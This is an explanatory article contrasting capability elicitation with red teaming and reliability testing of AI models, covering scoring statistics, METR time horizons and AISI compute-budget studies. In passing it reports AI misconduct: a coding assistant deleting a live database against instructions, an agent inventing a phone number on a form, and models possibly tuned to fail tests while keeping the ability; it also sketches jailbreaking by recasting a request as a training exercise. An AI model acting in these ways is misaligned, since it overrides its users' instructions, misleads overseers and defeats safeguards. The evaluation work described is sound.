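# Why capability elicitation and red teaming give opposite pictures of what AI models can do

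## What are the two kinds of testing, and what does each say about the same models?

Evaluators test AI models in two ways, and in 2026 the two gave opposite pictures of the same generation of models. In *More compute, more capability*, researchers at the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) found that larger compute budgets bring out abilities that ordinary tests miss, most of all in the newest models. In *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) at Princeton University found that two years of rapid gains in ability had brought only small gains in reliability.

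The Princeton study and the paper behind AISI's result, McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues' *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (2026), both include GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5, but their aims differ. AISI's work is elicitation, which is any effort to get the best performance on a task from an existing model through prompting, tools, larger budgets, repeated attempts or further training. The elicitation gap is the difference between a model's score in a plain test and its score after serious effort of this kind. Princeton's study is failure-finding work, which looks for inputs or conditions on which a model fails and includes red teaming, robustness research and reliability studies.

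Both results can easily be true of the same model. Evaluators can show that a model is able to do something by finding one set of conditions in which it succeeds, and they can show that nobody should count on it to do so by finding some ordinary conditions in which it fails.

### Models, agents and tests

A language model is a program trained on a very large body of text to predict how a text continues. The prompt is whatever a user or tester enters, such as a question, a set of instructions or a pile of documents. The model builds its reply one token at a time (a token is a piece of text, often a short word). At each step it assigns a probability to every token in its vocabulary and draws one at random, with likelier tokens drawn more often, so the same prompt can produce a correct answer once and a wrong one the next time. Lowering a setting called temperature reduces this randomness but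 never quite removes it. Rabanser and colleagues set it to zero wherever the model allowed it and still expected some variation, from rounding in the arithmetic and from other traffic on the servers.

An agent is a model that takes actions through software called a scaffold. The scaffold passes the model's output to tools such as a command line or a web browser, feeds the results back, and repeats this until the agent submits an answer or reaches a limit. The limit is usually a token budget, which caps how much text the model may read and write on one task. An agent can use millions of tokens on a task that takes a skilled human an hour, so a budget that looks generous may run out early. McFadyen and colleagues compare testing an agent on a tight budget to examining a human expert under severe time pressure.

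Fine-tuning is further training of a finished model on a smaller, chosen set of examples. Developers use it to teach a model to follow instructions and refuse dangerous requests, but a modest amount of fine-tuning can also undo the refusals. Training a model to refuse is one kind of safeguard. Others include filters and monitoring that aim to stop the model from giving harmful help.

A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule, which lets people compare models. Two teams using the same benchmark can still run different tests, because each chooses its own protocol, which is everything apart from the model: the prompt, tools, budget, number of attempts, feedback, and scoring. In some of McFadyen's runs, the model was told after each submission whether its answer was correct, while in others it was told only that the answer had been saved.

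### Where elicitation came from

Testing for dangerous abilities took shape in 2023. *Model evaluation for extreme risks* (Shevlane, Farquhar and colleagues, 2023) proposed that developers check whether a model has abilities that could cause harm on the scale of tens of thousands of deaths or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage, and separately whether it is inclined to use them. Some of this testing had already begun. ARC Evals, the Alignment Research Center team that later became the independent evaluator METR, had tested GPT-4 and Claude before their wider release for "self-proliferation", which covers breaking out of a local environment, earning money and buying computing power. OpenAI and its outside testers had tried GPT-4 on hacking and on buying certain chemicals. Google DeepMind had a game in which the model must get an unsuspecting person to say a chosen word. The British government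 set up the AI Safety Institute (AISI), also in 2023.

Simply running a model and recording its score can miss abilities it already has. Shevlane and colleagues give the example of GPT-3, which had existed for many months before researchers showed that prompting it to reason step by step raised its performance significantly. They therefore wanted testers to bring out such latent abilities by designing better prompts or by fine-tuning.

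They also excluded risks from models that perform important tasks incompetently, because they thought existing tests of accuracy and robustness suited those risks better. So at least on this side, the separation between the two kinds of testing was deliberate.

### Where failure-finding came from

The name "red teaming" comes from war games. Majumdar, Pendleton and Gupta (2025), in *Red Teaming AI Red Teaming*, trace it to Kriegsspiel, a tabletop exercise that the Prussian army adopted in 1812, with blue pieces for the Prussians and red for the enemy. During the Cold War, the RAND Corporation ran simulations for the US government in which a red team played the Soviet Union. In the 1980s, the US National Security Agency applied the idea to computers and had independent evaluators attack classified systems to find weak points. Few AI researchers knew the term when ChatGPT came out in November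 2022. Less than a year later, the hacker conference DEF CON hosted the largest AI red-teaming exercise up to then. Majumdar and colleagues think the practice has narrowed, because AI red teams mostly look for flaws in an existing model, whereas military red teams questioned a whole plan and its assumptions.

A different approach comes from aircraft and reactor engineers, who test for failures that can happen without an attacker. They test aircraft software against broken sensors, extreme temperatures and turbulence, and set targets for how often catastrophic errors may happen (in US aviation, one per billion flight hours). Software and machine-learning researchers do similar tests, such as feeding a program malformed input or rewording a question. The Princeton study follows this tradition and leaves out deliberate attacks. Its testers make changes that a user might make by accident, such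 as writing "end my plan" instead of "cancel my subscription". A model is brittle if its performance drops sharply after a change that should not matter.

Some scholars of language and mind question what benchmark scores measure. *Misrepresented Technological Solutions in Imagined Futures* (2024) argues that journalists and some researchers credit AI systems with language understanding and general reasoning without grounds. *Stop treating ‘AGI’ as the north-star goal of AI research* (2025) collects objections to performance claims and to the notion of general intelligence. The linguist Emily Bender goes further in *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), arguing that the term "AI" has never referred to a coherent set of technologies and began as a marketing label.

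One can reject Bender's view of the field and still worry about inferring an ability from a score. *Open-World Evaluations for Measuring Frontier AI Capabilities* (Kapoor, Kirgis and colleagues, 2026) gives an example. A model that always guesses will score better on multiple-choice medical questions than one that admits ignorance, but guessing does harm when a doctor is relying on the answer.

### Two meanings of "red teaming"

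People now use "red teaming" for two largely unrelated activities. One is breaking a model's safeguards by getting it to produce what its developer has tried to prevent. This is the common meaning in the AI industry. *On the Framing Effect of AI Red-Teaming Instructions* (2026) examines the instructions that developers and researchers give to red teams, and these instructions generally ask for harmful content. The other activity is showing that a model is incompetent, for example that it miscounts, loses track, or refunds the wrong amount.

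Suppose a tester asks a model for code that exploits a flaw in a server, and the model refuses. The safeguard has held this time, but the tester hasn't learned whether the model could write the code. If the tester then presents the request as a training exercise and the model complies, the safeguard has failed whether or not the code works. The code must work, however, to show that the model can write such an exploit. A headline that a red team "broke" a model in an afternoon is therefore no evidence that the model lacks ability, and may be evidence that it is capable.

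*Evaluating Human-AI Safety* (2026) notes that many red-teaming exercises tend to end once harmful content appears, and that their reports rarely compare the result with what a motivated person could do using an ordinary web search. This may be changing. In July 2026, Axios reported in *AI's hacking skills are outgrowing existing tests* that Anthropic, Amazon, Google, Microsoft and others were building a benchmark for what a jailbreak (a prompt that gets past a model's safeguards) lets an attacker achieve, rather than only whether one is possible.

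Practitioners do not agree on what "red teaming" means either. Among the red teamers interviewed for *Organization Matters* (2025), staff at outsourcing firms described simulated attacks that look for technical risks, a risk manager described something closer to content moderation in advance, and one member of a four-person team described dividing up a list of keywords. CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University, found the line between red teaming and capability elicitation particularly unclear, with many people using the terms interchangeably. Armadin, for example, uses elicitation in what it sells as "continuous AI red teaming". Its co-founder told Axios that the company's agents had passed every public hacking benchmark within four weeks, thanks to additional training and human expertise.

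One remedy CSET suggests is to also run each exercise on a version of the model without safeguards. Testers can then use that version to measure what the model can do, and compare the two versions' results to measure how well the safeguards work.

### The mistake each group fears

Elicitation testers worry most about calling a dangerous model safe. METR's elicitation guidelines (2024) give three reasons for testing an enhanced version of a model rather than the model as it comes. A thief or an insider might fine-tune the model for dangerous tasks. If the model is widely released, many users will try many prompts. And the developer might have adjusted the model to fail the test's particular tasks while keeping the underlying ability.

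These worries led METR to set rules about which failures count. An evaluator sorts failures by how easy they would be to fix. "Spurious" failures include a bug that cuts off the instructions, a refusal on ethical grounds, and giving up with plenty of budget left. The evaluator fixes these and runs the task again, or counts the run as a success. "Real" failures, such as faulty reasoning about a tricky technical concept, count if honest efforts to fix them on practice tasks have not worked. "Tradeoffs" fall in between, because a fix that helps on one kind of task may hurt on another, and the evaluator has some choice in how to treat them. Decisions about which runs to drop or repeat must not lower the total score.

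This way of grading is lopsided, which suits a test meant to warn. But evaluators could also use it to excuse real failures, so METR's guidelines treat a failure as spurious only if a person with no special knowledge of the task could spot and correct it. They also include advice on avoiding overestimates, mainly those caused by memorised answers. METR called its recommendations "somewhat informed and reasoned guesses only" and had not yet used them in a full evaluation.

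Failure-finders mostly worry about people relying on products that do not work. Rabanser and colleagues open with such cases: Replit's coding assistant, which deleted a live database against instructions, and a New York City chatbot that gave businesses illegal advice. Narayanan and Kapoor recount an older case in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), in which the health-software company Epic's tool for predicting sepsis looked accurate in the company's own validation but then missed two thirds of cases in hospitals. Failure-finders are also wary of impressive demonstrations. When Google announced that its agents had built an operating system for $916, Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues responded with *Did Google’s AI agents really build an operating system for $916?* (2026), which called for independent evaluation.

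This kind of testing counts any failure the user would experience, including a wrong answer that occurs because the scaffold cut off the instructions. One success proves little, so the tester repeats the task, rewords it and makes the tools malfunction. Rabanser and colleagues remark that if an agent gets nine tasks in ten right and nobody can predict which one it will get wrong, people may still find it useful as an assistant but should not let it work alone.

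In both kinds of testing, a success is stronger evidence than a failure. A fair success under elicitation shows that the model has the ability, but a failure may only mean that nobody tried hard enough. CSET observes that red teaming can prove that a weakness exists but cannot guarantee that there are none.

### Tasks with and without an answer key

Some of the disagreement comes from the choice of tasks. Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, see a "growing chasm" between AI performance on verifiable tasks, where success is easy to check, and on open-ended ones. They consider advanced AI transformative and expect its capabilities to keep improving quickly, but they think that human and organisational change will determine how quickly it affects society.

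Part of their evidence is an experiment by Kirgis, Kapoor, Schwartz and colleagues (2026), reported in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* The team gave agents six days and thousands of dollars of computing to answer the central questions of two unpublished AI papers. The agents completed all the engineering without human help, but the papers' original authors reviewed the agents' submissions and rejected both. The team's account, *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research* (2026), describes agents that dropped their most ambitious targets within the first day and finished with more than half of their budget for model use unspent.

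Under METR's guidelines, much of that would count as spurious. The guidelines list settling for an easier version of the task with budget to spare among the problems to fix before a score counts. Kirgis and colleagues treated it as a finding about the agents. Who is right depends on whether a better scaffold or a little training would fix the behavior, and the experiment could not settle that. It also covered only two papers, and the reviewers knew that a machine had written the submissions and may have preferred their own approach. Two cases from one summer can show that a gap exists but can hardly show that it is growing. The team plans to repeat the exercise with newer models.

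### People who do both

The idea for that experiment came from co-authors at AISI. Two of them, Harry Coppock and Cozmin Ududec, also worked on the study of larger budgets, and both co-wrote *Open-World Evaluations* with Kapoor, Rabanser and others from the Princeton reliability team. AISI covers both capabilities and safeguards in its *Frontier AI Trends Report*, and its Red Team publishes on the AISI blog. It also searches the logs of its capability tests for the ways agents fail, as it describes in *Assuring agent safety evaluations by analysing transcripts*. The word "groups" therefore describes aims and habits here more than separate sets of people.

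In their joint paper, Kapoor and colleagues argue that benchmarks can overstate and understate ability at the same time, and they describe a test of their own that either side could cite. They asked an agent to build a simple iPhone app and get it into Apple's App Store. The app went live, but along the way the agent forgot where certain credentials were, so a person had to step in, and it made up a phone number for Apple's review form.

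## How can one model score both near 100% and near zero on the same tasks?

The agent that got an app into Apple's App Store had one attempt at one task. Testers more often run each task several times, and because a model's output is partly random, the model often succeeds on some runs and fails on others. Testers then have to combine these results into a single score, and the usual ways of doing so give very different numbers.

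Let p be the chance that a model succeeds at a task in one run. Pass@1 is p, averaged over the tasks. Pass@k is the chance that at least one of k runs succeeds. All k runs fail with probability (1 − p)^k, so pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)^k. Pass^k is the chance that all k runs succeed, which is p^k. Both formulas assume the runs are independent.

If a model has a 70% chance of solving a task on each independent attempt (p = 0.7) and makes eight attempts (k = 8), the chance that all eight fail is 0.3^8, or about 1 in 15,000, so pass@8 is 99.99%. The chance that all eight succeed is 0.7^8, so pass^8 is 5.8%.

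Testers can calculate both scores from one log. Suppose a model succeeds in five of eight runs and the tester wants the scores for k = 3. There are 56 ways to pick three of the runs. Only one pick contains no successes, so pass@3 is 55/56, or 98%. Ten picks contain only successes, so pass^3 is 10/56, or 18%.

The right score depends on what happens when an attempt fails. Pass@k suits an attacker, who can try an exploit eight times and see at once whether it worked. It is too high when nobody can tell which of the eight answers is right, or when a failed attempt does lasting harm, such as deleting a live database. Pass^k suits a company whose agent handles the same kind of refund all day and has to get every one right.

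### Uneven tasks

The 94-point gap in the first example assumes the model has the same chance of solving every task. If the model always solves some tasks and never solves others, the gap shrinks, even when its average success rate stays the same.

| How success is spread over the tasks | pass@1 | pass@8 | pass^8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every task has p = 0.7 | 70% | 99.99% | 5.8% |
| 70% of tasks always succeed, 30% never do | 70% | 70% | 70% |
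| Every task has p = 0.5 | 50% | 99.6% | 0.4% |
| A third always succeed, a third never do, a third have p = 0.5 | 50% | 66.5% | 33.5% |

On a single task, the difference between pass@k and pass^k is the chance that the k runs include both successes and failures. A task that the model always or never solves adds nothing to the difference. Testers therefore have to calculate both scores for each task before averaging. With k = 8, putting an overall average of 50% into the formulas always gives 99.6% and 0.4%. But if the model always solves half the tasks and never solves the other half, both scores should be 50%.

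Real results look more like the last row. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* reports GPT-5's results on tasks that take a human expert between 90 minutes and three hours, which is close to the limit of what the model could do. GPT-5 succeeded every time on about a third of them, failed every time on another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

A reanalysis of METR's data on 26 models and 228 tasks supports the same conclusion. In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, Nguyen and Fithian (2026) found that all of the model's runs had the same outcome in 83% of model-task pairs. The figure would have been about 60% if the runs had been independent, with success depending only on the model and the length of the task. The scores for "any run succeeds" and "all runs succeed" therefore differ by 17 points on average, rather than 40. That average includes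 many tasks that were far too easy or far too hard for the model, and the gap is wider on tasks near a model's limit, as GPT-5's results show. Still, the choice of score accounts for a gap of perhaps 15 to 35 points on these tasks, not 90.

### The best prompt and the worst prompt

The same thing happens when testers vary the prompt instead of repeating it. Someone doing elicitation tries many prompts and reports the best result, while someone looking for failures tries many and reports the worst. A new prompt can raise the best result or lower the worst, but it can't bring them closer together, so the two reports move apart as testing goes on, even though the model hasn't changed.

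Suppose a model's success rate depends on the wording of the request and ranges evenly from 50% to 90%. With one randomly chosen prompt, both testers expect to report 70%. With three prompts each, they expect a best case of 80% and a worst case of 60%. With 19 prompts each, those figures become 88% and 52%. In practice, testers will probably reach the extremes with fewer prompts, because a good tester uses the last result to choose the next prompt.

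Some of the spread may be luck. If 20 prompts all have a true success rate of 70% and each is run ten times, there is a 96% chance that at least one succeeds nine or ten times, and also a 96% chance that at least one succeeds five times or fewer. A tester could easily publish the first result as a breakthrough in prompting, or the second as evidence that the model is brittle. Testers can avoid this mistake by choosing a prompt on one set of tasks and measuring it on another. METR does this with its scaffolds, which it picks and adjusts on a small development set before running the larger test set. Testers looking for failures can do the same by trying their worst prompt on fresh tasks.

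### What one success or one failure proves

A fair success shows that a model can do a task, and a failure shows that it can fail, but neither shows how often it succeeds. If a model succeeds in its only run, its success rate could be anything above 5%, at the usual 95% confidence level. If the tester made a thousand attempts and published the only one that worked, the rate is probably well below 1%.

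A clean record gives an upper limit on the failure rate. If a model fails a fraction f of the time, the chance of n runs without a failure is (1 − f)^n. Setting this to 5% and solving for f gives roughly 3/n, which statisticians call the rule of three. A hundred clean runs leave a failure rate of up to 3%, and 300 leave up to 1%. The rule slightly overestimates the limit for small n, where the exact figures are 31% for eight clean runs and 39% for six. METR's standard procedure is to run each task six times, so a perfect record on one task is weak evidence that the model will keep succeeding at it.

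The rule also applies to successes. If a safeguard holds through 1,000 attempts to break it, the true rate of break-ins could still be 0.3%. At that rate, an attacker who made another 1,000 attempts would have a 95% chance of getting through at least once.

All of this applies to independent trials drawn from the conditions in which the model will later be used. Three hundred runs of one task are not 300 independent trials, because runs of the same task tend to give similar results. Nguyen and Fithian's statistical model gives less weight to repeated runs for this reason. A tester who wants to know how a model will do on the next task learns more from 300 different tasks than from 300 runs of one task.

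### METR's time horizon

*Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025) introduced the best-known measure of what AI agents can do, the 50% time horizon. This is the time humans typically take to complete the tasks that a model completes half the time. It doesn't measure how long the agent works, since agents that succeed are usually several times faster than humans.

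METR first pays professionals in software, machine learning and security to do the tasks, and times them. It takes the geometric mean of the successful times, an average that gives less weight to one very slow attempt. Where it has no usable human time, a researcher estimates one. The model then attempts each task, typically six or eight times, and a program marks each run as a pass or a fail. METR checks the runs for cheating and checks that the token budget was large enough, because too small a budget would lower the horizon.

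Finally, METR fits a curve to the results. For a task that takes a human time t, the predicted chance of success is

p = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β).

This is a logistic curve on a logarithmic scale of time, with two adjustable numbers for each model, h and β. When t equals h, the formula gives one half, so h is the 50% horizon. The value of β sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. Setting p to 0.8 and solving for t gives the 80% horizon, h × (1/4)^(1/β).

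On 3 March 2026 METR corrected a mistaken penalty in its fitting procedure that had made all the curves too shallow. The correction lowered the 50% horizons of recent models by up to 20%. Claude Opus 4.6, which had the longest horizon METR had measured at that point, now had a 50% horizon of 11 hours 59 minutes, according to a note on modelling assumptions by METR (2026). Its 80% horizon was only about 1 hour 10 minutes, or 1 hour 16 minutes after an adjustment in the note that raised the figure by 9%. Ajeya Cotra of METR gives a 95% confidence interval of 5.3 to 66 hours for the 50% figure in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (2026).

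Newer models have gone well past this. METR considers any estimate above 16 hours unreliable on the task suite it used for Opus 4.6. It introduced longer and more open-ended tasks in its November update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). In a news report on that update, *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work*, Faisal (2026) writes that models such as GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks that take a person about a working week, but that most of the human times in the new suite are estimates. Opus 4.6 is still the better example here because METR has published so much about how the model's figures change under different assumptions.

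### Why the 50% and 80% figures are so far apart

Opus 4.6's 50% horizon is ten times as long as its 80% horizon, which means that β in the formula is small. Each doubling of task length cuts the model's odds of success by only about a third, so it takes more than three doublings for the odds to fall from four to one (80%) to even (50%).

Success falls slowly as tasks get longer, partly because the time a task takes a human is a rough guide to how hard it is for a model. Among tasks that take people about two hours, GPT-5 always solved some and never solved others. If difficulty tracked length exactly, the model would succeed at nearly every task up to some length and fail at nearly every longer one, and the two horizons would be almost the same.

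The shape of the fitted curve exaggerates the gap between the 50% and 80% horizons. A steep logistic curve predicts near-certain success on very short tasks, but models occasionally fail at those too. If a curve gives such failures odds of one in a thousand, even a few of them count heavily against it, so the best-fitting curve is shallower. This lowers the 80% horizon and, for a model near the top of the suite's range, raises the 50% horizon. METR tested this by changing Opus 4.6's results so that it succeeded in every run on tasks shorter than 15 minutes. The 80% horizon almost doubled, to more than two hours, but the 50% horizon fell from 12 hours to nine, even though the altered results were strictly better than the real ones. So occasional failures on trivial tasks, which are the kind red teamers look for, can lengthen a strong model's headline 50% horizon.

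Other reasonable curves bring the two figures closer together. The curve that best predicted results on tasks it had not been fitted to uses the same slope for every model. For Opus 4.6, it gives roughly 8 hours 20 minutes and 1 hour 35 minutes, which differ by a factor of about five. Errors in the human times also affect the figures. METR estimates that 80% of individual human attempts fall within a factor of three of a task's true length, and that 80% of researchers' estimates fall within a factor of four. Because of these errors, the longest tasks in the suite are probably somewhat shorter than their labels. Correcting for the errors in the standard fit gives 7 hours 38 minutes and 1 hour 16 minutes, though METR warns against relying on these numbers.

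A few tasks can also change the result substantially. When METR left out the tasks whose text is public, Opus 4.6's 50% horizon dropped to 7 hours 11 minutes, almost entirely because this removed a few machine-learning problems on which it had done very well. Anthropic told METR that it had not trained on them. An earlier critique, *How to game the METR plot*, noted that the original suite had only 14 tasks between one and four hours, the range in which the leading models of 2025 were competing. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1*, the January 2026 revision of the suite, has 31 tasks of eight hours or more, but METR had timed humans on only five of them.

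Equal jumps on the chart can also reflect different amounts of progress. Nguyen and Fithian allowed difficulty for AI to rise with human completion time in any pattern, and found that it barely rises between two and 30 minutes in this suite. A small improvement in success rates can therefore move a model's horizon from four minutes to 15, while moving it from 30 minutes to five hours takes a large improvement.

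The trend over time is much more robust than the individual figures. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, ErnestScribbler (2026) carried the uncertainty in the human times through to the final results. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis, whereas a systematic error as large as the usual difference between two people's times would shift the horizons themselves by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. Most such errors affect old and new models alike, so they largely cancel out in the growth rate. But if METR gave its harder tasks to more skilled people, the doubling time could be wrong too, and ErnestScribbler did not have the data to check this.

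### Why there is no 99% figure

Time horizons at 50% or 80% success are not much use to someone deciding whether to leave an agent unsupervised. In a January note on the limits of its method, METR (2026) says that some work needs a success rate of at least 98% before automating it is worthwhile. Extending Opus 4.6's curve to 99% would give a horizon of about 20 seconds, but that number would mostly reflect the shape of the curve and a few odd failures on very short tasks.

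METR doesn't report a 99% horizon because it could not measure one accurately. It would need many more tasks, and very short ones, which are hard to design and to time people on. According to the January note, METR would need about 300 highly varied tasks in each band of lengths, which is also what the rule of three gives for a failure rate of 1%. The tasks would also have to be nearly free of errors. If 2% of them were broken or unfair, even a perfect model would score 98%, and METR would estimate every model's 99% horizon as zero.

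METR expects that a true 99% horizon would grow at about the same pace as the 50% and 80% horizons, because those two have grown in parallel. That parallel growth is weaker evidence than it seems, because both horizons come from the same two-parameter curve. METR also notes that a model's 80% horizon can fall when the model gets better at very hard tasks. This suite can't show how quickly models are approaching 99% reliability on tasks of a given length.

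## How is measured capability pushed upward, and by how much?

METR's horizons, like all test scores, depend partly on how much help the evaluator gave the model. An evaluator can raise the same model's score by writing a better prompt, putting the model inside better software, letting it work longer, accepting more than one answer, or training it further. The gains vary widely. In 2026, letting models work longer added about 12 percentage points to their scores on a hard mathematics benchmark but almost nothing to their scores on a medical one.

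### Prompts and scaffolds

Changing the prompt takes the least effort. An evaluator can describe what a good answer looks like, tell the model to reason before it answers, or put a few solved examples ahead of the real question. The examples help because a model continues the text it is given, and careful solutions are usually followed by another careful solution. The same tendency can lower a score. *Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models* (Greenblatt, Roger et al., 2024) mentions an experiment in which some models gave worse answers to users who introduced themselves as uneducated.

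A scaffold can give a model abilities that a prompt cannot. For example, a model with a command line can run its code and read the error message instead of guessing whether the code works. METR mostly uses two scaffolds, ReAct and Triframe. In ReAct, the model takes an action, sees the result, and repeats. In Triframe, before each action, one copy of the model suggests a strategy, several copies propose actions, and several more compare the proposals. The scaffold then carries out only the highest-rated action.

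Some readers of METR's charts suspected that its scaffolds, ReAct and Triframe, were limiting the models' performance, because Anthropic and OpenAI have put far more work into Claude Code and Codex, the coding products they tuned for their own models. In February, METR (2026) tested this by running Claude Opus 4.5 in Claude Code and GPT-5 in Codex on its time-horizon tasks. Neither product did clearly better than METR's scaffolds. When METR resampled the results many times to see how much luck was involved, Claude Code beat ReAct in 50.7% of the samples, and Codex beat Triframe in 14.5%. One likely reason is that people mostly use both products interactively, checking in as the model works. GPT-5 sometimes ended its runs in Codex by offering more help, although no user was there to reply.

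Gundlach, Brown and colleagues put more weight on scaffolds than METR does, and think the choice of scaffold sometimes matters nearly as much as the choice of model. Both findings could hold if most of the benefit comes from having a competent scaffold at all, since METR compared competent scaffolds with each other. The fit between scaffold and model also seems to matter. In METR's preliminary measurements, Opus 4.5 did better with ReAct and GPT-5 with Triframe.

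### Longer runs and more answers

A larger token budget can exceed the model's context window, which is the amount of text it can take in at once. A run of ten million tokens, for example, is far too long for a window of 200,000. Context compaction gets around this limit. When the text of the run passes a threshold, the model writes a summary of the earlier steps, and the scaffold replaces those steps with the summary. The agent can then continue almost indefinitely, though it loses whatever the summary left out.

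An evaluator can also let the agent submit more than one answer in a single run. If the agent gets feedback on its answers, the run ends at the first correct one. Otherwise, the agent has to judge whether to refine its last answer or try something else.

Instead of one long run, a model can be given several short ones and scored by pass@k, which requires only one of the k runs to succeed. Outside a test, somebody has to pick one of the answers, so best-of-n sampling uses a selector, such as a second model or a program that runs checks, to choose among n answers from the model. If the selector picks a correct answer with probability q whenever there is at least one, the best-of-n score is q times pass@n. For example, a model that succeeds 20% of the time has a pass@10 of 89%. If q is 60%, its best-of-10 score is 54%, while choosing at random would bring the score back to 20%.

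### What larger budgets added on seven benchmarks

McFadyen and colleagues measured several of these methods under the same conditions. Their main experiment used six models released between May 2025 and March 2026: Claude Opus 4, 4.5 and 4.6, and GPT-5, 5.2 and 5.4. They tested them on five benchmarks:

- TerminalBench 2.0, which covers work at a command line
- SWE-Bench Pro, which covers changes to real software projects
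- FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems
- Humanity's Last Exam, a set of expert questions from many fields
- the hard part of HealthBench, which grades replies to medical conversations against doctors' criteria

They added existing AISI results for an overlapping set of models on two cybersecurity benchmarks, one with 71 short tasks and the other with a single long exercise on a simulated network.

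Each model attempted each task five times per condition. In the main experiment, that meant five runs with feedback and five without, all in the same ReAct-style scaffold. Context compaction began at 130,000 tokens. An agent could submit up to 999 answers, but the run stopped if a separate model judged three or more consecutive answers to be essentially the same.

The table gives the average gain across all six models in percentage points, except for HealthBench's budget gain, which is in points on HealthBench's own scale. The budget gain is the improvement over the score at the largest budget that published tests typically use. The resubmission gain is the difference between a model's first answer and the best result it reached later in the run. Both gains come from the same runs, so they overlap and cannot be added.

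| Benchmark | Tasks | Typical budget | Tested budget | Gain from budget | Gain from resubmission |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath | 12 | 1M tokens | 10M | +11.7 | +6.4 |
| Humanity's Last Exam | 100 | 64,000 | 5M | +11.9 | +17.3 |
| TerminalBench | 86 | 7.3M | 10M | +1.3 | +10.4 |
| SWE-Bench Pro | 100 | 16M | 30M | +0.3 | +14.4 |
| HealthBench | 100 | 16,000 | 10M | +0.3 | +14.2 |

The two large budget gains are rough estimates. Each has a spread of more than ten points, and with only 12 FrontierMath problems, each problem is worth about eight points.

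The gains on the software benchmarks are small partly because published tests of these benchmarks already allow millions of tokens. AISI also reports that going from one million tokens to ten million raised performance on the two software benchmarks by about 25%. An elicitation gap therefore depends heavily on what the evaluator treats as the plain test, and readers often can't tell what that was. Of the 61 published sources for these benchmarks that McFadyen and colleagues reviewed, 69% gave no token limit and 56% did not say how many times the model had run each task.

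HealthBench looks odd in the table, with a budget 600 times larger adding nothing while extra submissions added 14 points. The likely explanation is that medical replies are short. Models made 90% of their resubmission gain within three answers, which probably fit inside the usual 16,000 tokens. (The resubmission figure also uses a cruder pass-or-fail version of the HealthBench score.)

Splitting the same total budget among ten separate runs helped most on the two benchmarks where the model only answers questions. Moving from pass@1 with the full budget to pass@10 with a tenth of the budget per run raised the score from 50% to 78% on HealthBench and from 42% to 61% on Humanity's Last Exam. On the other three benchmarks, the gain was three to six points. Work that builds on earlier steps needs a long run, and on SWE-Bench Pro ten short runs overtook one long run only when the total budget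 reached 23 to 30 million tokens.

More answers also mean more chances for a faulty grader to pass a wrong one. A small, cheap model graded Humanity's Last Exam, so McFadyen and colleagues had two stronger models regrade a sample. The cheap model had passed one of 2,186 wrong answers and rejected 22 of 184 correct ones, so if anything, its errors made the scores too low.

### Capability curves

AISI argues that evaluators should report a capability curve, which plots performance against the compute the model was allowed to use, instead of a single score. If the curve is still rising where the test stops, the final score is only a lower bound on the model's capability. McFadyen and colleagues found that every model's curve was still rising at the highest compute limit on TerminalBench and on the short cyber tasks. On HealthBench, every curve had flattened within the usual compute limit.

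A flat curve doesn't prove that a model has reached its limit. Without feedback, between 92% and 100% of runs on FrontierMath, HealthBench and SWE-Bench Pro ended with budget left over because the model kept giving the same answer. A larger token budget in the same scaffold would not have helped these runs, but a scaffold that pushed the model towards new ideas might have.

The curves also differ between generations of models. McFadyen and colleagues separated three possible reasons. Reach is the share of tasks that a model solves in at least two runs, so a single lucky success doesn't count. Reliability is how often it solves the tasks within its reach. Efficiency is how few tokens it needs to solve them.

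Newer models had greater reach on all six benchmarks in this analysis, which left out the single long cyber exercise. From the oldest model to the newest, the estimated chance that a task of average difficulty was within reach rose by 63 points on FrontierMath, 49 on the short cyber tasks and 25 on TerminalBench, but by less than four on SWE-Bench Pro. Reliability improved by 10 to 60 points on every benchmark except HealthBench. Efficiency improved on four of the six, most of all on the short cyber tasks, where the newest model needed about a quarter as many output tokens as the oldest, or about 40% as many on tasks that every model could solve.

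This kind of reliability is less demanding than the kind the Princeton team measured. A run counts as a success if any submission in it is correct, and the test doesn't involve rewording the task or breaking the tools. AISI also found that newer models did worse than their predecessors on roughly 10% to 30% of tasks, depending on the benchmark.

### Cyber tasks

Token budgets matter especially in cybersecurity. In *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks*, a joint study by AISI and the security company Irregular, models released from November 2025 onwards made good use of budgets 10 to 50 times larger than evaluators normally allowed. About 8% of AISI's tasks were solved only when the budget rose from 10 million to 50 million tokens. Each doubling of the budget raised the success rate by about the same number of percentage points. AISI illustrates this with a model that succeeds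 5% of the time with 2 million tokens and 30% with 50 million, which is about five points per doubling.

At the 50-million-token limit, these runs cost around $10 on average and less than $60 at most, which is cheap for anyone interested in a single task. Evaluators pay much more because they need many tasks and several runs of each. AISI and Irregular suggest choosing a budget based on the cost per success, which is the cost of all attempts divided by the number that worked. The cost per success starts high because small budgets produce few successes, falls as the budget grows, and rises again once the extra tokens go to runs that have already gone wrong.

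AISI estimates that, at the current frontier, raising the token budget from 2.5 million to 50 million lengthens the 80% time horizon on its short cyber tasks from about two hours to about 14. For one recent model, the same change lengthened it from around 40 minutes to around four hours. Newer models gain more from the extra tokens, so the past year's trend in time horizons is about 60% steeper at the larger budget, and the estimated doubling time is more than a third shorter.

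A small token budget lowers measured performance most on long tasks. AISI looked up the fewest tokens any agent had needed for each of 289 cyber and software tasks, and found that this number rises almost in proportion to the time a skilled human takes. A fixed budget therefore cuts off the longest tasks first, and those tasks determine a strong model's time horizon. The relationship is loose, though. AISI's rule of thumb is thousands of tokens for a one-minute task, millions for an hour-long task and billions for a week-long task, which is a much faster rise than the curve it fitted.

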